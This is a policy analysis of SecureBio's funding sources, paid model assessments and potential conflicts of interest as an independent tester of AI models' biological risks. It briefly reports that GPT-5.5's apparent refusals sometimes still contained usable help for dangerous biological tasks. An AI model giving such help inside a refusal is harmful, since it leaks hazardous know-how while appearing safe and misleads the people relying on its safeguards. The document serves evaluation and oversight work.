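Only $55,550 of that is specifically for the AI team's work. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* describes $37,000 for a study of how experts do on the VCT as a group, and the rest paid for the dashboard of model scores. Another $4 million went to outbreak detection, SecureBio's other main activity. SecureBio can spend the general support on either. Mueller and Donoughe also list a multi-year Coefficient Giving grant among the AI team's 2025 achievements. That may be the $4 million or a later grant whose size isn't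 public.

Developers help fund SecureBio through the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum manages. The fund has received more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the fund supported the development of the VCT, so four AI companies helped pay for a test that three of them later used on their own models. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists SecureBio among 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million. SecureBio's grant was for testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The grants averaged more than $450,000, but the Forum doesn't publish individual amounts.

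A pooled fund gives each company less influence than a direct payment would. A separate organization, the Meridian Institute, used to run the fund, which gave further protection from company influence. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the industry body has managed the money itself since then.

Developers also pay SecureBio directly, for licences and for projects such as pre-release assessments, but Mueller and Donoughe give no prices. A licence creates less of a conflict than an assessment because the developer runs the test and SecureBio doesn't judge the model, although licence income still depends on developers wanting the tests.

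SecureBio also has two government clients. CAISI gave it a contract for biological research and development, and the European Commission's AI Office is paying for biological evaluations by a consortium that includes SecureBio, GovAI, SaferAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. SecureBio expects its part to take three years and to include building the VCT into the Commission's assessment framework.

These contracts bring in money that no developer controls. They also mean that a developer may hold a licence for a test that a regulator will use to judge it. SecureBio bans training on its questions and withholds some of them, and these precautions matter more here than for a voluntary benchmark.

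| Funder | Purpose | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | General support over three years | $4,000,000 |
| Coefficient Giving | Outbreak detection, two grants | $4,000,000 |
| Coefficient Giving | Biosecurity research over three years | $1,420,937 |
| Coefficient Giving | VCT group study and score dashboard | $55,550 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Outbreak detection, about one year | $17.2 million |
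| AI Safety Fund | The VCT, agentic tests and other research | None |
| AI developers | Licences, assessments and other projects | None |
| CAISI and the European Commission | Research and biological evaluations | None |

Private donors may add to this. SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio*, from January 2024, mentions that Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, was recommending SecureBio to donors. Without the missing amounts, outsiders can't work out what share of the AI team's budget comes from the companies it tests. That share would be a better measure of its independence than the length of the list.

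### Who pays for pre-release assessments?

Developers typically pay SecureBio when its AI team evaluates their models, and OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for GPT-5.5, according to Jeff Kaufman's *Thoughts on Taking OpenAI Foundation Funding*. Kaufman leads Detection, the SecureBio division that works on outbreaks.

SecureBio says in its principles for model assessment that it asks some companies to cover its costs and accepts no money for other engagements, but it doesn't explain how it decides. It also says it never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it promises to disclose in every public report whether it received funding.

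The GPT-5.5 report, which came out before the principles, doesn't appear to contain that disclosure, so its readers had to learn who paid from a personal post by the head of a different division. The summary post on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention funding either, but the longer technical report may.

A ban on payment by results addresses the crudest conflict of interest, in which a tester earns more for a favorable finding, but not the tester's hope of being hired again. An evaluator that took no payment from developers would avoid the problem, but it would need donors to cover the salaries of specialists in virology and machine learning. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as in larger and better-established industries, but the question of who should pay them is harder.

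### The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million

The biggest grant, $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, went to Detection, the part of SecureBio that doesn't test models. SecureBio announced the grant in the summer of 2026, and it is nearly twice the total of the published Coefficient Giving grants. Detection sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs to find pathogens that nobody thought to look for. The money is mainly meant to cut the time from collecting a sample to getting a usable result from fourteen days to three.

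The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI are separate but have close ties. Kaufman notes that the foundation's endowment is its stake in OpenAI and that the two boards are almost identical. He began the discussions with Yo Shavit, who was working on national security policy at OpenAI at the time, and later met Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder. Shavit and Zaremba both moved to the foundation during the talks. The foundation also plans to support independent testing of AI models, so it could one day offer money to SecureBio's AI team too.

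SecureBio may spend the grant only on Detection, and the terms place no limits on what anyone at SecureBio can publish. Detection and the AI team have separate leaders and budgets. According to Kaufman, SecureBio keeps the money in its own account, and nobody in Detection reviews the AI team's reports before publication. He has promised to speak out if anyone uses Detection's funding to put pressure on the AI team, and to resign if necessary.

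These are sensible protections, but the separation isn't complete. The two divisions have the same executive director, and in 2025 they worked together on an AI tool that sorts suspicious genetic sequences. The restricted grant could also free money for the AI team if Detection no longer needs a share of Coefficient Giving's general support. The AI team encouraged Kaufman to accept the grant because it didn't expect any effect on its work.

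Some of Detection's interests also favor alarming results over lenient ones. In its announcement, SecureBio cites its own finding that leading models outscore every human expert it has tested as a reason to build faster detection. Alarming results from the AI team therefore help Detection raise money. They also help sell biological tests, since a developer that thought its models harmless would have little use for such tests. SecureBio could therefore be biased toward overstating the danger as well as understating it.

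### Staff who changed sides

Few cases are documented, and none shows that a developer gained influence over an assessment. Kaufman left Google to join the detection project about four years before the OpenAI Foundation grant. Google develops the Gemini models that SecureBio tests, but Kaufman doesn't work on those tests.

The Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, reports a move in the other direction, by Anjali Gopal from SecureBio to Anthropic. Her role at SecureBio is well documented, since she signed its 2024 letter to NIST with Esvelt and colleagues, but the move needs a better source. If it happened, it would give Anthropic someone who knows the strengths and weaknesses of SecureBio's early work, and perhaps make the company more inclined to use SecureBio's tests, but it wouldn't show that SecureBio treats Anthropic gently.

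In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe announced that he was stepping down as director of SecureBio's AI team to take on "complementary work", and that Jasper Götting, who had led the team's research since 2024, would replace him. Because Götting already worked at SecureBio, he is unlikely to have brought loyalty to a developer into the role.

### Grading its own work

SecureBio helps to build safeguards and also tests models that may contain them. Its website presents measurement and mitigation as two parts of its AI work. Testing safeguards it helped to build creates what accountants call a self-review threat, since people tend to judge their own work kindly or miss the same flaws they missed the first time.

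The second problem is probably more serious here. SecureBio's refusal test, BioTIER, and its lists of dangerous topics for filtering training data seem to rest on related categories. If SecureBio's biologists overlooked a dangerous topic, a developer using their list would leave it in the training data, and BioTIER would contain no questions about it. The model would get a good score without anyone being dishonest. A test written by people who had never seen the list would be more likely to reveal the gap.

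Outsiders can't check how often this happens, because SecureBio hasn't named the models that used its material. SecureBio promises in its principles to disclose conflicts of interest other than funding, and it could easily keep that promise by stating in each report whether it supplied anything for the model's safeguards. The GPT-5.6 summary post has no such statement, although SecureBio had reviewed the threat model behind OpenAI's biological safeguards the year before.

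One reason to accept the overlap is that few people know both virology and language models well enough to do either job. Another is that someone who has helped to build a filter knows where filters tend to fail. SecureBio's results for OpenAI also show no sign of bias in its own favor, since it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on BioTIER than the best models.

### Why a developer might get a lenient assessment

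Developers set the terms on which SecureBio sees an unreleased model, and one that dislikes a report can decide not to invite SecureBio back. Kaufman considers this a bigger threat to evaluators' honesty than any payment. He thinks it gives evaluators a strong incentive to talk about companies in ways that make the companies want to work with them again.

SecureBio makes a milder version of the same complaint in its policy writing, saying that companies often define the scope of testing themselves and have no obligation to act on what an evaluator finds. It ends its post on GPT-5.6 Sol by thanking OpenAI's Preparedness Team for the opportunity and saying it looks forward to more work with developers. This is ordinary politeness, but it is also consistent with SecureBio's need for developers to invite it back.

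The pressure could affect a report without anyone consciously choosing to soften it. An evaluator can put an awkward result on page ten, choose "relatively robust" over "unreliable", or decide that a test ruined by refusals isn't worth complaining about. Kaufman doesn't expect OpenAI to make explicit demands, but he worries that evaluators will gradually become more generous without being asked.

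Developers can also get lenient assessments even if every evaluator is honest. If some evaluators are stricter than others, by temperament or method, a company can keep inviting the ones whose reports it likes. xAI, for example, publicized LatchBio's analysis of Grok 4.6, in which Grok did better than its rivals. LatchBio may have been fair, but xAI would have had little reason to publicize a bad result.

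Having diverse funders protects SecureBio's independence less than it appears to. Kaufman estimates that refusing money connected to OpenAI would have delayed Detection's work by about six months, and that refusing money connected to any AI company would have made it extremely hard to raise any money. He counts donations from Anthropic's employees, and probably money from Coefficient Giving, as connected to AI companies. His estimate concerns Detection, but the AI team also relies on Coefficient Giving, the AI Safety Fund and the developers themselves.

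### Why its findings may still be sound

The best evidence of SecureBio's independence comes from April 2026, when its AI team was assessing GPT-5.5 and OpenAI was paying for the assessment. At the same time, Detection was waiting to hear about the OpenAI Foundation grant after months of encouraging talks, and the AI team's leaders knew this. If money were going to affect a report, this was a likely time.

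SecureBio nevertheless reported that GPT-5.5's refusals sometimes contained usable help, a finding that OpenAI's summary left out. A compromised evaluator could also have omitted it without saying anything false.

Still, the report is milder than Kaufman's account of it. He calls this the biggest of the team's concerns and says that the safeguards on these tests were "illusory". The report's opening summary says that the models showed "relatively robust refusals" in conversation. It warns that wording a prompt differently could weaken them, but only the later sections on individual tests explain that a refusal could contain the solution. The milder summary is defensible, because the models mostly did redirect dangerous questions in conversation. But it could also be a small example of the drift that Kaufman fears, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

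OpenAI's behavior afterwards is more reassuring. It invited SecureBio back for GPT-5.6 Sol, with better access than before, and later for GPT-6.2 Astra. At least in these cases, criticism didn't lead OpenAI to withdraw SecureBio's access.

SecureBio also has a reputation to protect with CAISI and the European Commission, clients that would have little use for an evaluator known to flatter developers. Anthropic or Google could object if SecureBio's tests systematically favored OpenAI, but rivalry between the companies would not prevent a bias they all liked, such as a lenient standard for the whole industry.

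SecureBio's scores are probably reliable, because they come from fixed procedures and others can partly reproduce them. Its descriptions of a result's seriousness deserve more caution, because they depend on judgment, and a wish to keep a developer's goodwill could affect them without anyone being able to tell.

### What would settle the question?

Some events would be much better evidence about SecureBio's independence than another critical paragraph in a report, such as SecureBio publishing a finding that a developer had asked it to withhold, a developer refusing access after a harsh report, or SecureBio publicly asking a company to delay a release. SecureBio's published reports and principles describe no such events.

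We can infer little from this absence. A refusal of access might never become public, since the evaluator would have signed a confidentiality agreement and would still hope to be invited again. The two sides would normally settle a dispute over wording in private. SecureBio may never have found anything that justified calling for a delay, since its results in 2026 mostly showed gradual progress.

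A hypothetical example illustrates how weak the evidence is. Suppose that a fully independent evaluator would call for a delay in one assessment out of 20, and a compromised one never would. SecureBio has taken part in at least six assessments for OpenAI, counting its review of gpt-oss. An independent evaluator would have about a 74% chance of not calling for a delay in any of six assessments (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that SecureBio was compromised should then raise that estimate to only about 58%.

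SecureBio may also regard such calls as outside its job. When a critic urged Kaufman to open every report with a warning that AI development should slow down or stop, he replied that he personally agreed but that such a warning didn't belong in technical reports, because it would distract readers and lead people to dismiss the work. He was speaking for Detection, but if the AI team takes a similar view, its silence on release decisions reflects a choice about its role and isn't evidence of pressure from developers.

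The same critic suggested that a grant lasting several years would have been a real gesture of independence. Kaufman answered that SecureBio had asked for only one year of funding, and conceded that this might have been a mistake. Longer grants would also help the AI team stay independent, since an evaluator with three years of secure income can better afford to lose a client.

### Would required testing change the incentives?

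A legal right of access would stop developers from choosing more agreeable evaluators, as long as developers didn't also choose who used the right. SecureBio has proposed that the US government require independent biological evaluations of any model it buys or deploys. Developers that submitted to testing and dealt with the risks it identified would get some protection from liability. The proposal would cover only models for government use, and SecureBio doesn't specify who should pay the evaluators. The proposal would also create more work for organizations like SecureBio, which is a reason to examine its details but not to reject it.

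Virginia took a smaller step in 2026, when its legislature told a state commission to study a system of "Independent Verification Organizations", expert bodies that would check AI models against safety benchmarks and award a seal to those that passed. Developers would take part voluntarily, and if they could also choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers would have much the same incentives as SecureBio has now.

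Even without such a system, the European Commission, rather than the developers, is SecureBio's paying client for the work under their contract. Kaufman thinks required access should come with official rules on which payments and donations evaluators may accept, when they must step aside and what they must disclose. He doubts those rules would have prohibited the OpenAI Foundation's grant.
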